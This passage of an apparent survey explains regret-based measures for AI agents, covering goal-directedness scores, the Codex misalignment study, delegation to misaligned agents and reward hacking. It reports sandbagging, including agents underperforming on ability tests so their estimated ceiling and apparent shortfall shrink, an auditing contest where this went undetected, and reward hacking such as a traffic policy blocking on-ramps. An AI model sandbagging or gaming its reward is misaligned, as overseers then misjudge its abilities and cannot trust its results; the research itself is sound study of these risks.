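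They varied the share of telling mazes in the underlying distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested each trained agent on 256 telling mazes. Standard training needed a share of around 10 percent to learn the right goal in the corner and key environments, and about 1 percent in the dish environment. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner environment at 1 percent. The strongest one, whose adversary could also edit mazes and had access to the exact optimum for each, was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. This robustness required more computing time, with a typical run taking about 80 minutes instead of 40.

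The exact optimum came from an algorithm that solves each maze, and such algorithms are seldom available for real tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried an estimate that is easier to obtain, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze. In the key environment, the maze-editing adversary did worse with this estimate than standard training did. The agent rarely gets a high return by chance in the mazes that reveal misalignment, so the estimated optimum is too low there and large regret looks small. Anyone who uses an agent's own record in place of the optimum faces this problem, because the record leaves out better policies that the agent has never tried.

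The method also needs a reliable reward in the rare mazes and an adversary that can find or make them. When the distribution contained none of these mazes, the main versions of the method failed, but a version whose adversary could move the cheese succeeded.

Regret that no policy can avoid weakens the guarantee further. Suppose some mazes are so foggy that no mouse can get its regret below 0.4, while in clear mazes a mouse could get it to zero. Every mouse's worst regret is then at least 0.4, so a mouse that reaches 0.4 in the foggy mazes minimizes the worst regret even if it also has an avoidable regret of 0.4 in the clear ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the rule so that training keeps reducing regret elsewhere once the worst case can't improve.

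### An informed reference for conversations

RegretBench, the clarification benchmark from *One More Turn, Less Regret*, uses an informed reference. Like the agent filling the grocer's window, a language model receives an ambiguous request and can either ask a question or answer. For example, "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" is ambiguous because several forts have that name. The reference planner doesn't know which fort the user means either, so it also has to ask.

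For each request, the benchmark lists possible intentions and the facts that distinguish them, such as the country a fort is in. One intention is correct, but the model isn't told which, and each is equally likely. The model asks questions in its own words, software matches each question to one of the distinguishing facts, and another language model plays the user. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct intention and 0 otherwise, with deductions for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes and for events such as asking an unhelpful question or refusing to commit. The benchmark computes normalized regret for each request, where 0 means matching the planner and 1 means doing no better than answering immediately.

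The main test used factual questions, a cooperative user and at most five questioning turns. These are some of the results:

| Model | Right intention | Average questioning turns | Reward | Regret | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.563 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.337 | 0.582 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.972 |
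| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.274 | 0.623 | 1.016 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 5.231 | 8.752 |

Llama 4 Scout identifies the right intention as often as GPT 4.1 does but has far more regret, because it takes longer and incurs more penalties. K2-V2 almost never asks, so its normalized regret is close to 1. K2Think V2 is right three quarters of the time, but it takes so long that it scores far below a model that never asks. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the lowest normalized regret, misses more than half of the value that clarification could add.

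GPT 4.1 has slightly less raw regret than Gemini, but Gemini has slightly less normalized regret and a slightly higher reward. Reward and raw regret should rank the models identically if both models are compared with the same reference. Adding each model's reward to its raw regret gives the planner's value, which is 0.998 for Gemini and 0.996 for GPT 4.1. This difference in the reference is about as large as the difference in raw regret, so it makes sense to treat the two models as tied on raw regret.

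The planner's value is 0.998 out of a maximum of 1, so it almost always finds the right intention and loses almost no value in the process. Of Gemini's regret of 0.34, about 0.16 comes from settling on the wrong intention, 0.14 from the tokens it writes and 0.04 from penalties. Some of the 0.14 may be unavoidable, because Gemini has to write its questions as sentences while the planner picks from a fixed set.

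The models did worse with less helpful users. When the simulated user gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash's normalized regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.74 to 0.85. Short instructions on when to ask and when to answer helped a little, lowering Qwen's regret with a cooperative user to 0.71. In a test on product recommendations, normalized regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so none of the three did noticeably better than answering immediately.

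The paper gives further reasons to read its scores as relative to the benchmark. The software may fail to recognize a useful question, and simulated users don't capture everything real people do. The size of the penalty for asking a question is also a choice, and the paper notes that extra confirmation may be worth having where the stakes are high. A hospital could be right to use an assistant that double-checks drug doses even if it has higher regret on RegretBench than one that doesn't.

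### Can distance from the optimum show harm?

Marklund and colleagues object that distance from the optimum can't separate beneficial agents from detrimental ones, let alone identify catastrophic ones. The grocer's agent scores 60 against an optimum of 100, so its regret is 40. Its regret would be the same whether the shop would score 40 without it, so that the agent adds 20 points, or 80, so that it reduces the score by 20.

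The objection applies especially to theorems that prove high regret. The boat that circles in the lagoon has close to the highest possible regret if only winning matters, but it harms nobody. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can suffer almost the worst possible regret, which means that it may miss nearly all the available reward. Their result doesn't establish whether this would be a disaster or only a missed opportunity.

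A higher optimum makes the problem worse. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with superintelligent agents, and the best policy for such an agent might be worth a million points to the principal. A helpful agent worth 60 points and a harmful one worth 0 would then have regrets of 999,940 and 1,000,000, which are nearly indistinguishable on any scale that runs up to the optimum.

A defender of the optimum can reply that comparison with the no-agent value can miss errors too. Without a mouse in the maze, nobody collects the cheese, so the no-agent value is 0. A mouse that has learned the wrong goal and runs to the corner, ignoring the cheese, also earns 0, so it has no regret against the no-agent value. Comparison with the optimum reveals the error while it is still harmless, which is when a developer would most like to find it.

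Defenders can also point out that regret rules out harm if it is low enough. If the optimum is 100 and the no-agent value is 40, any agent with a regret below 60 leaves the principal better off than having no agent. If one of the agent's options is to leave everything as it would be without the agent, the optimum is at least as high as the no-agent value, so an agent with zero regret can't be harmful.

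Unless regret is zero, this reply depends on knowing how well the principal would do without the agent, so much of the objection still holds. The reply also works only for upper limits on regret. A researcher who proves that an agent's regret must be large still has to show that the principal would have been better off without the agent before concluding that it is dangerous.

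## What does comparison with the best the agent could have done show?

Regret against the optimum combines what an agent can't do with what it can do but doesn't. The grocer's original agent earned 60, against a ceiling of 75 and an optimum of 100, so its regret of 40 has two parts:

J(optimum) − J(agent) = [J(optimum) − J(ceiling)] + [J(ceiling) − J(agent)] = 25 + 15

Comparing the agent with the best it could have done counts only the 15 points it could have earned but didn't, and excludes the 25 it was not capable of earning.

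People make the same distinction when they judge each other. A grocer wouldn't blame a new clerk for failing to predict a heat wave, but might blame one who ordered more milk without looking in the fridge. The split can also help a developer choose a remedy, since recovering the 25 points takes a more capable agent, while better training or clearer instructions might recover the 15 from the existing agent.

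### Code that is worse than the model can write

Researchers at OpenAI applied this distinction to Codex, a family of language models trained to write code. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they look for problems that greater capability won't fix and may make worse. Codex learned to continue text as its training data would, so if a prompt contains buggy code, it may add more buggy code even if it could write correct code.

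The appendix gives sufficient conditions for calling a model misaligned with its user's intent. A model that outputs B when the user would prefer A is misaligned if it is capable of outputting A and of telling when the user wants A and when the user wants B. The second condition excludes a model that can't work out what the user wants.

Here, a model counts as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by prompting it better, fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or editing its internals, as long as the technique draws out an ability the model already had. It also counts as capable of the task if it can do another task that requires this one.

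To test Codex, the researchers took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave the models 158 problems. Some prompts began with three correct worked examples, some with three buggy ones, and some with none. The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

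The code that a model writes after good examples serves here as an estimate of its capability ceiling. But unusual input might confuse the model, in which case it can't write good code after bad examples. The researchers think this explains little of the gap, because Codex's training data contained plenty of poor code with the same ordinary kinds of mistake. Still, the weak point of any comparison with a capability ceiling is that it infers what a model could do in one situation from what it does in another.

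A developer could turn the Codex definition into a routine metric by asking human raters to count how often a model obviously does worse than it can. The raters would need a list of the model's abilities. An essay twice the requested length would count against a model that can keep to a length, but a wrong product would not count against a model that can't multiply long numbers without a calculator. Many answers would be hard to classify, so the count would give a range and not an exact rate.

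### From a verdict to a score

In their 2025 study of language models, Everitt and colleagues put unused ability on a scale. They call the result goal-directedness, meaning how far an agent uses its abilities toward a goal that someone has given it:

Goal-directedness = (J(agent) − J(random play)) / (J(capability ceiling) − J(random play))

The ceiling is the most that any policy with the agent's level of relevant ability could earn. The score equals 1 minus normalized regret, with the ceiling as the reference and random play as the floor. If random ordering earns 10, the grocer's agent, which earns 60 against a ceiling of 75, scores (60 − 10)/(75 − 10), or about 0.77, and has a normalized regret of about 0.23.

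- **A score of 1** means that the agent uses its abilities fully. It may still do the task badly.
- **A score of 0** means that it does no better than random play.
- **A negative score** means that it does worse than random play.
- **A score above 1** means that the researcher has misjudged the agent's abilities, since no agent can exceed its true ceiling.

A negative score can come from deliberate failure or from honest confusion. Neuropsychologists use scores below chance to catch people who fake an impairment on multiple-choice tests. They reason that someone who knows nothing scores at chance, so a person who scores far lower must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a model can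 underperform on instruction without scoring below chance. Outside multiple-choice tests, an agent that misreads "tallest" as "shortest" will do worse than random play even though it isn't failing on purpose.

Other researchers count ability as part of goal-directedness. In their interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) define goal-directedness as the ability to steer the world toward an outcome. They argue that a model with bad goals is less dangerous if it is incompetent. In their simulated business, random decisions score about 0.5, and a model would have to seek out the worst decisions to score 0.

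GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run in that simulation, mostly by exceeding its budget, while GPT-4o averaged less than one. By their definition, these errors make GPT-3.5 Turbo less goal-directed. Under the formula above, they would instead lower its ceiling, provided it also overspends when tested on budgeting alone. A measure should include competence for someone worried about how much damage a model could do, but not for a developer who wants to know whether a model is using the abilities it has.

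### Estimating a ceiling

A researcher can observe what an agent does, but not the best it could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimate this best possible performance by choosing tasks that break down into smaller ones. They test a model on each smaller task separately, then simulate an agent that has the same strengths and weaknesses and always combines the smaller tasks properly.

In these tasks, the model types commands to measure and stack blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. Each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The model can take any number of measurements.

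| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower out of two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The abilities for Cognitive Effort, plus building a given arrangement |
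| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The simulation is simplest for Information Gathering. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 centimeters tall. The best two-block tower is 17 centimeters, and a random pair averages 16. The researchers recorded the model's errors when its only task was to estimate heights. For each block, they draw one of these errors at random. If the errors are +0.2, −0.7 and +0.6, the blocks appear to be 9.2, 7.3 and 7.6 centimeters tall. The simulated agent stacks the two that appear tallest, the 9 and the 7, and gets a tower of 16 centimeters.

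Everitt and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. Suppose the average is 16.8 centimeters, while the model's real towers average 16.4. Its score is (16.4 − 16)/(16.8 − 16), or 0.5. The real towers are 0.6 centimeters short of the optimum, 0.2 because the model's ability to measure is limited and 0.4 because it didn't fully use the ability it has.

Cognitive Effort needs a longer simulation. Five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, and a model may not think of all of them, so the researchers ask it to list as many arrangements as it can and count how many it finds. The simulated agent considers that many random arrangements, judges each with an error drawn from the model's evaluation test, and selects the one that looks best. The simulation then uses another random draw to reproduce the model's mistakes in selecting. For Plan and Execute, it also moves blocks to the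 wrong tower, drawing the number from the model's results when its only job was to build.

### What eight models did

Everitt and colleagues ran this experiment in March and April 2025 on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each task and small task 30 times with 3, 4 and 5 blocks. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often invented the environment's replies. They left out runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. These were mostly runs by the smaller models, so leaving them out may have raised those models' scores.

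Most models did not use their abilities fully, even with so few blocks. The Plan and Execute task shows how the score differs from performance. One action in five went wrong at random, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full use of their abilities on this task despite imperfect results, because they built about as well during the full task as when building was their only job. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower.

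The clearest sign of unused ability was that all the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead without doing so and built a suboptimal tower.

Taking fewer measurements isn't always a fault. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then took three more measurements of the two that seemed tallest and ignored the others. It built the tallest possible tower. The score handles such cases correctly because it compares the towers and not the amount of work.

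A low score could also have causes other than lack of effort, since language models can do worse as a conversation grows longer. To check for this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall, although it may explain some of it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

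Combining abilities may be an ability in itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, finds that agents often get most of the steps right and still fail the task as a whole. Some of these failures occur because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps without an error only about 36 percent of the time. The simulated agent makes the model's usual mistakes at every stage, so accumulated errors don't reduce the score. But if the model struggles to keep track of a plan while measuring, the simulated agent doesn't share that weakness, so the estimated ceiling is too high and the model's inability looks like a lack of effort.

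The evidence on this point is mixed. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the task. In three of the four tasks, however, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best. In the Information Gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, which suggests that effort plays some part. Even with encouragement, it remained far below its estimated ceiling, so either encouragement is a weak way to get a model to try harder or the model could not have fully reached the ceiling.

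### Unused ability in newer models

The blocks tasks may be too easy to compare newer models. According to a commenter in the forum thread *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95 percent and GPT-4 above 70 percent. A more goal-directed model could hardly score higher. The commenter adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, with a known way to calculate overall performance from performance on the parts. Ordering stock for a shop isn't such a task, because nobody has a formula for calculating profit from skill at forecasting and haggling.

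Everitt and colleagues expect results on suitable tasks to be informative about other tasks, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks collapses and the model can rebuild it or give up.

Studies from 2026 find similar behavior in newer models but don't estimate a ceiling. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about data. GPT-5.5 often answered without using a tool to look at the data, much like the models that measured each block only once. At low reasoning effort, it did so in 96 percent of tasks on one benchmark and 98 percent on another. At high effort, its accuracy on one of the benchmarks was 0.49 when it looked and 0.20 when it didn't.

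The gap between 0.49 and 0.20 may overstate what GPT-5.5 would gain from always looking, since the model may look more often when a question is easy to check. The study also found that turning on reasoning stopped GPT-5.4 from answering without looking, but more reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.5, which needed a setup that required outside evidence.

A raw score doesn't show whether an agent could have done better. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all scored about 62 out of 100 on gathering the evidence a task required. They may have been unable to find the missing evidence, or may not have looked for it. To find out which, a researcher would have to test evidence gathering on its own, as Everitt and colleagues did with measuring.

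### Which policies are within an agent's ability?

The ceiling is defined over all policies with the agent's level of ability, so researchers have to decide which policies qualify. For current language models, the answer depends heavily on how much reasoning the researchers allow. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 35.0 percent of tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at its highest. If we count random play as zero, the model at low effort scores 0.69 against a ceiling that allows the highest effort, but could score 1 against a ceiling that allows only low effort.

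The choice can also change how models compare. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply when they reasoned more, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Measuring each model against its own best performance at maximum effort would therefore lower the Claude 5.5 models' scores at ordinary settings and leave Claude Sonnet 4.5's almost unchanged. The newer models would appear to leave more ability unused because they gain more from extra reasoning.

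Extra effort also costs money. In *Mine Odyssey*, maximum effort raised the cost from $10.47 to $19.21 per task. A principal who wouldn't pay the extra $8.74 per task for 15.6 more successes per hundred tasks is better served by low effort. If the reward includes the cost, the best policy within the model's ability may be to think less. In that case, the model has no unused ability that the principal would want it to use.

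Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. The Codex definition counts an ability that a small amount of fine-tuning can draw out, whereas Everitt and colleagues test models as they are, so the Codex ceiling can be higher. No sharp line separates drawing out an ability from teaching a new one, so any limit on the amount of training is partly a convention.

### Agents that lower their own ceiling

An estimated ceiling will be too low if the agent underperforms on the ability tests. Suppose the grocer's agent does badly on purpose when the developer tests its forecasting, and the developer therefore estimates its ceiling at 62 instead of 75. If the agent still earns 60 in the shop, its score rises from 0.77 to 50/52, or 0.96. It then appears to be doing nearly its best, although it serves the grocer no better than before.

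Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Marks, Cundy and Bloom (2025) describe a contest in which one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other team examined the models' answers and internals and tried training the models, but couldn't reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

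Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task did restore the sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for estimating the best a model can do than for detecting sandbagging. A developer can fine-tune every model in the same way before testing it and use the higher results, as long as the developer is willing to count any ability the training adds.

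Goal-directedness scores can expose some sandbagging without extra training. If the agent pretends to be so weak that the developer puts its ceiling at 55, its score in the shop is 50/45, or 1.11, and a score above 1 shows that the ceiling is wrong. If the agent instead does well on the ability tests and holds back in the shop, its score is low. The commenter in *GDM paper* suggests treating an unexpectedly low score as a possible warning of sandbagging. An agent that holds back equally in both places goes undetected because it looks the same as a weak agent doing its best.

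An agent's ceiling also comes out too low if it puts little effort into a dull ability test, even if it isn't being deceptive. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less motivation than large ones, which fits their finding that models measured more carefully when measuring was the whole task. They accept, though, that an agent could find the large task more motivating.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's behavior is consistent with any goal if we can assume any planner. Testing the agent's abilities separately limits which planners we can assume, which allows the method to provide evidence about motives, but only if the agent was trying during the tests.

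### Unused for which goal?

A low score shows that an agent didn't use its abilities for the stated goal, though it may have used them for something else. In the business simulation by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o did well on most tasks but poorly when the most profitable decisions were illegal or conflicted with the company's values. They suggest that its training to avoid harm may be responsible. The refusals look like wasted ability if the reward counts only profit, but refusing may have been the best policy available if the principal also cares about the law.

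Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained models to be harmless, keep answers short or finish promptly, and that these aims can conflict with careful block stacking. They also don't treat a higher score as always better, because an agent that pursues its goal too single-mindedly may use unsafe means. A developer who wants to measure misalignment therefore has to use the principal's true reward in the formula, which also accounts for what the principal would forbid.

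In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a less welcome example of a model using its ability for something other than its goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, which made the task easier and the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key.

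The model had just solved a harder version of the maze, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain these detours. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The detours did little harm, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. But an attraction to keys and a reluctance to measure would lower a goal-directedness score in the same way, even though a developer would correct them differently.

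Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it would run the same way in each case.

This argument is strongest against attempts to discover what an agent wants. A regret score assumes less about the agent, because the researcher specifies the principal's reward and measures how well the agent serves it. The grocer can learn that the agent earned 15 points fewer than it could have without knowing what it wanted instead. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions fit.

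### Goals out of reach and mistaken beliefs

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what a score means when an agent can't affect the outcome. A stone in a maze with cheese can't move, so its behavior is as good as any behavior open to it, and a poorly designed measure would give it a perfect score for pursuing the cheese. They mainly criticize an earlier measure, which is based on how well we can predict an agent's behavior by assuming it is pursuing a goal. They grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid the problem, because it takes ability into account.

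The stone's ceiling equals the value of random play, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined but still better than a perfect score. An agent with a little ability is a bigger problem, because it gets a score that measurement error can change greatly. Suppose random play is worth 10, the ceiling is 11 and the agent earns 10.5, for a score of 0.5. If the measurement of the agent's earnings is off by up to 1 in either direction, the score could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. Scores are therefore unreliable on tasks that an agent can barely influence, and researchers should report the ceiling and the value of random play alongside them.

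The best an agent could have done is harder to define when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other heading away from the cheese, its best response depends on whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Similarly, when the grocer's agent haggles with a supplier's agent, the most it could have earned depends on how the supplier's agent would have answered each offer. Testing the grocer's agent's abilities one at a time wouldn't determine that amount. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in realistic simulations, but acknowledge that simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

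An agent can also do its best with a mistaken picture of the world. Arghal and colleagues tested this by training a probe, a small program, to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's picture of a maze from the model's internal activity. They used 300 mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide and gave the model the full map in text. The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 percent in the largest.

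They then worked out which moves would have been optimal if the maze had matched the probe's reconstruction. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. In the most maze-like layouts, which have no circular paths, the figure was 37.4 percent. Many of the errors are therefore consistent with an agent that heads for the goal but is slightly wrong about where things are.

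This evidence is only suggestive. There are only four possible moves and several may be optimal, so some matches will be coincidences. The probe identified only about 70 percent of the squares correctly, and it isn't clear how much the model relies on what the probe recovers. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they intervened in all its layers at once.

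Even so, the result shows that how much unused ability we find depends on what we hold fixed. If the ceiling assumes a correct reading of the map, all the wrong moves count against the model, but more than half of them may not count if the ceiling is the best it could do given its beliefs at the time. We should hold those beliefs fixed if we want to know whether the model is pursuing the goal, but not if we want to improve its performance, because it has the full map and might learn to read it more carefully.

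### A weak agent can do its best and still do harm

Suppose the grocer hands the ordering to a clumsy agent that earns 30 and could never earn more. Random play earns 10, so the agent's goal-directedness score is (30 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 1. Without the agent, the wholesaler's standing order would have earned 40, so the grocer is 10 points worse off even though the agent did the best it could.

Marklund and colleagues don't include the capability ceiling among the reference values they review, and they distinguish beneficial from detrimental performance without considering the agent's ability. In one of their examples, a robot accidentally knocks over a vase. The result is worse than having no robot, whether the robot was careless or couldn't steer any better.

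A defender of the ceiling could reply that the clumsy agent would have done better to leave the standing order alone. If it was able to do that, its ceiling was at least 40 and its score is at most 20/30, or about 0.67. Whether this reply works depends on whether the agent can tell when its own orders are worse than the standing order. An agent that can tell should hold back, and failing to do so is unused ability. If it can't tell, it doesn't meet the conditions for misalignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, but the shop still loses 10 points.

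## What does comparison with a human or an existing policy show?

A grocer deciding whether to let an agent take over the ordering needs to know whether the shop would do better if its experienced buyer kept doing it. The buyer would earn 70 and the agent 60, so the agent's regret against the buyer is 10. The optimum of 100 doesn't matter for this decision, because neither of them would reach it.

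The values must include each option's cost. If the buyer's wages come to 15 points and the agent costs almost nothing, the buyer is worth 55 to the grocer. The agent's regret is then −5, and the grocer should use the agent even though the buyer orders better.

### When a misaligned agent is worth using

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from their own. For example, an investor may pay a financial adviser's fees because the adviser knows more about markets. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Daniel Herrmann, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues study when a principal should delegate despite such differences while unsure what the agent is like. They consider the agent's alignment, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the options open to it.

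A principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision needs an almost perfectly aligned agent. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Otherwise, she could face a choice between those two options and do worse by delegating it.

Much less is enough to justify delegating a limited set of decisions. In one of their examples, the principal thinks rain is 50 percent likely and will have to accept or refuse a bet on it at odds she doesn't know yet. The agent is far too cautious. It puts the chance of rain at 60 percent whenever rain is coming and at 40 percent whenever it isn't. If she heard the agent say 60 percent, she would be certain of rain and would risk 90 cents to win 10, while the agent would refuse that bet. But whatever the odds, its choices are on average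 at least as good as the ones she would make from her own 50 percent estimate, so she should let it decide on any such bet.

Better information doesn't always make up for misalignment. In another example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Her best policy is to always open it, which earns 2 on average. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but he values opening it either 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice does. If Bob had Alice's values, his information would raise her average to 2.33. With his own values, he opens some boxes he should leave closed and leaves others closed that he should open. Her average is then 1.92, so she should decide for herself, though the difference is small.

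Reach can matter more than accuracy or alignment. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open five. Alice's boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if she opens them. She leaves the last one closed, so she averages 0.67. Bob's two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, which brings his average to 1.90 if he comes across all five equally often. Alice gains by delegating even if Bob keeps up to 1.23 of every payoff. More reach can also make delegation worse. For example, an ordering agent that can take out loans can bankrupt the shop.

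A fee is easy to miscount. In another example, the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice would leave it closed and earn nothing, while Bob's choices would earn her about $23 on average, before his fee of $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate, but on average she would lose about $2 if she pays only when Bob opens the box, and about $27 if she pays every time. Their scoring rule adds Bob's fee to the losses he avoids, so he is credited with avoiding a loss of $450 when he leaves a −400 box closed, while Alice is credited with $400 for the same choice. The fee therefore makes Bob look better, because the rule measures him and Alice against different standards.

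The principal may also be wrong about how aligned the agent is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can delegate without effort, put effort into studying the problem, or choose without studying it, and shows that mistaken beliefs about an AI's alignment can distort this decision. Suppose the grocer would lose 4 points from the effort of studying the week's order, and 9 from delegating to an agent with different taste in cheese. A grocer who expects to lose only 1 point from the difference in taste will delegate and end up 5 points worse off than if they had studied the order.

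Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn from experience by sometimes delegating, sometimes not, and comparing the results. This makes sense for milk orders, but they point out that it works less well as the stakes rise.

### Reward hacking as doing worse than a base policy

Developers can also use an existing policy to decide whether training has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behavior in the environment. Using a base policy lets the definition exclude rewards that had nothing to do with the true reward in the first place and specify how badly a policy must do before it counts as hacking.

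A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(optimized policy) < J(base policy)

One of their test environments simulates a highway where a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward depends on total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone learns to block the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway go fast while everyone else waits.

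Laidlaw and colleagues tested policies in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. The penalized policies were also trained on the proxy, but lost reward for departing from the base policy. For these policies, the table shows the best result among several kinds of penalty.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
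|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards speed | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | A small reward model stands in for a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

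Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five environments. The penalty made it possible to beat the base policy in all five, but by very different amounts. The penalized policy closed 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in insulin dosing, but only 21 percent in the pandemic. Beating a baseline therefore doesn't show that a policy is close to the best available. In the tomato environment, the penalized policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column can't be treated as an optimum.

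The penalty works because the proxy is most trustworthy where the base policy usually goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in which situations they reach and what they do there. Each gain is the change from the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, the formula guarantees only that the true reward does not fall by more than 1.25 standard deviations.

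χ² covers situations as well as actions, which matters because small differences in actions can add up. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized only differences in actions, even the best insulin-dosing policies did slightly worse than the base policy.

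### Repairing the reward

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) show that, under certain assumptions, their method resolves reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. They train a policy on the proxy reward, collect preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for behavior that the proxy overrated. They then train again with the corrected reward and repeat the process.

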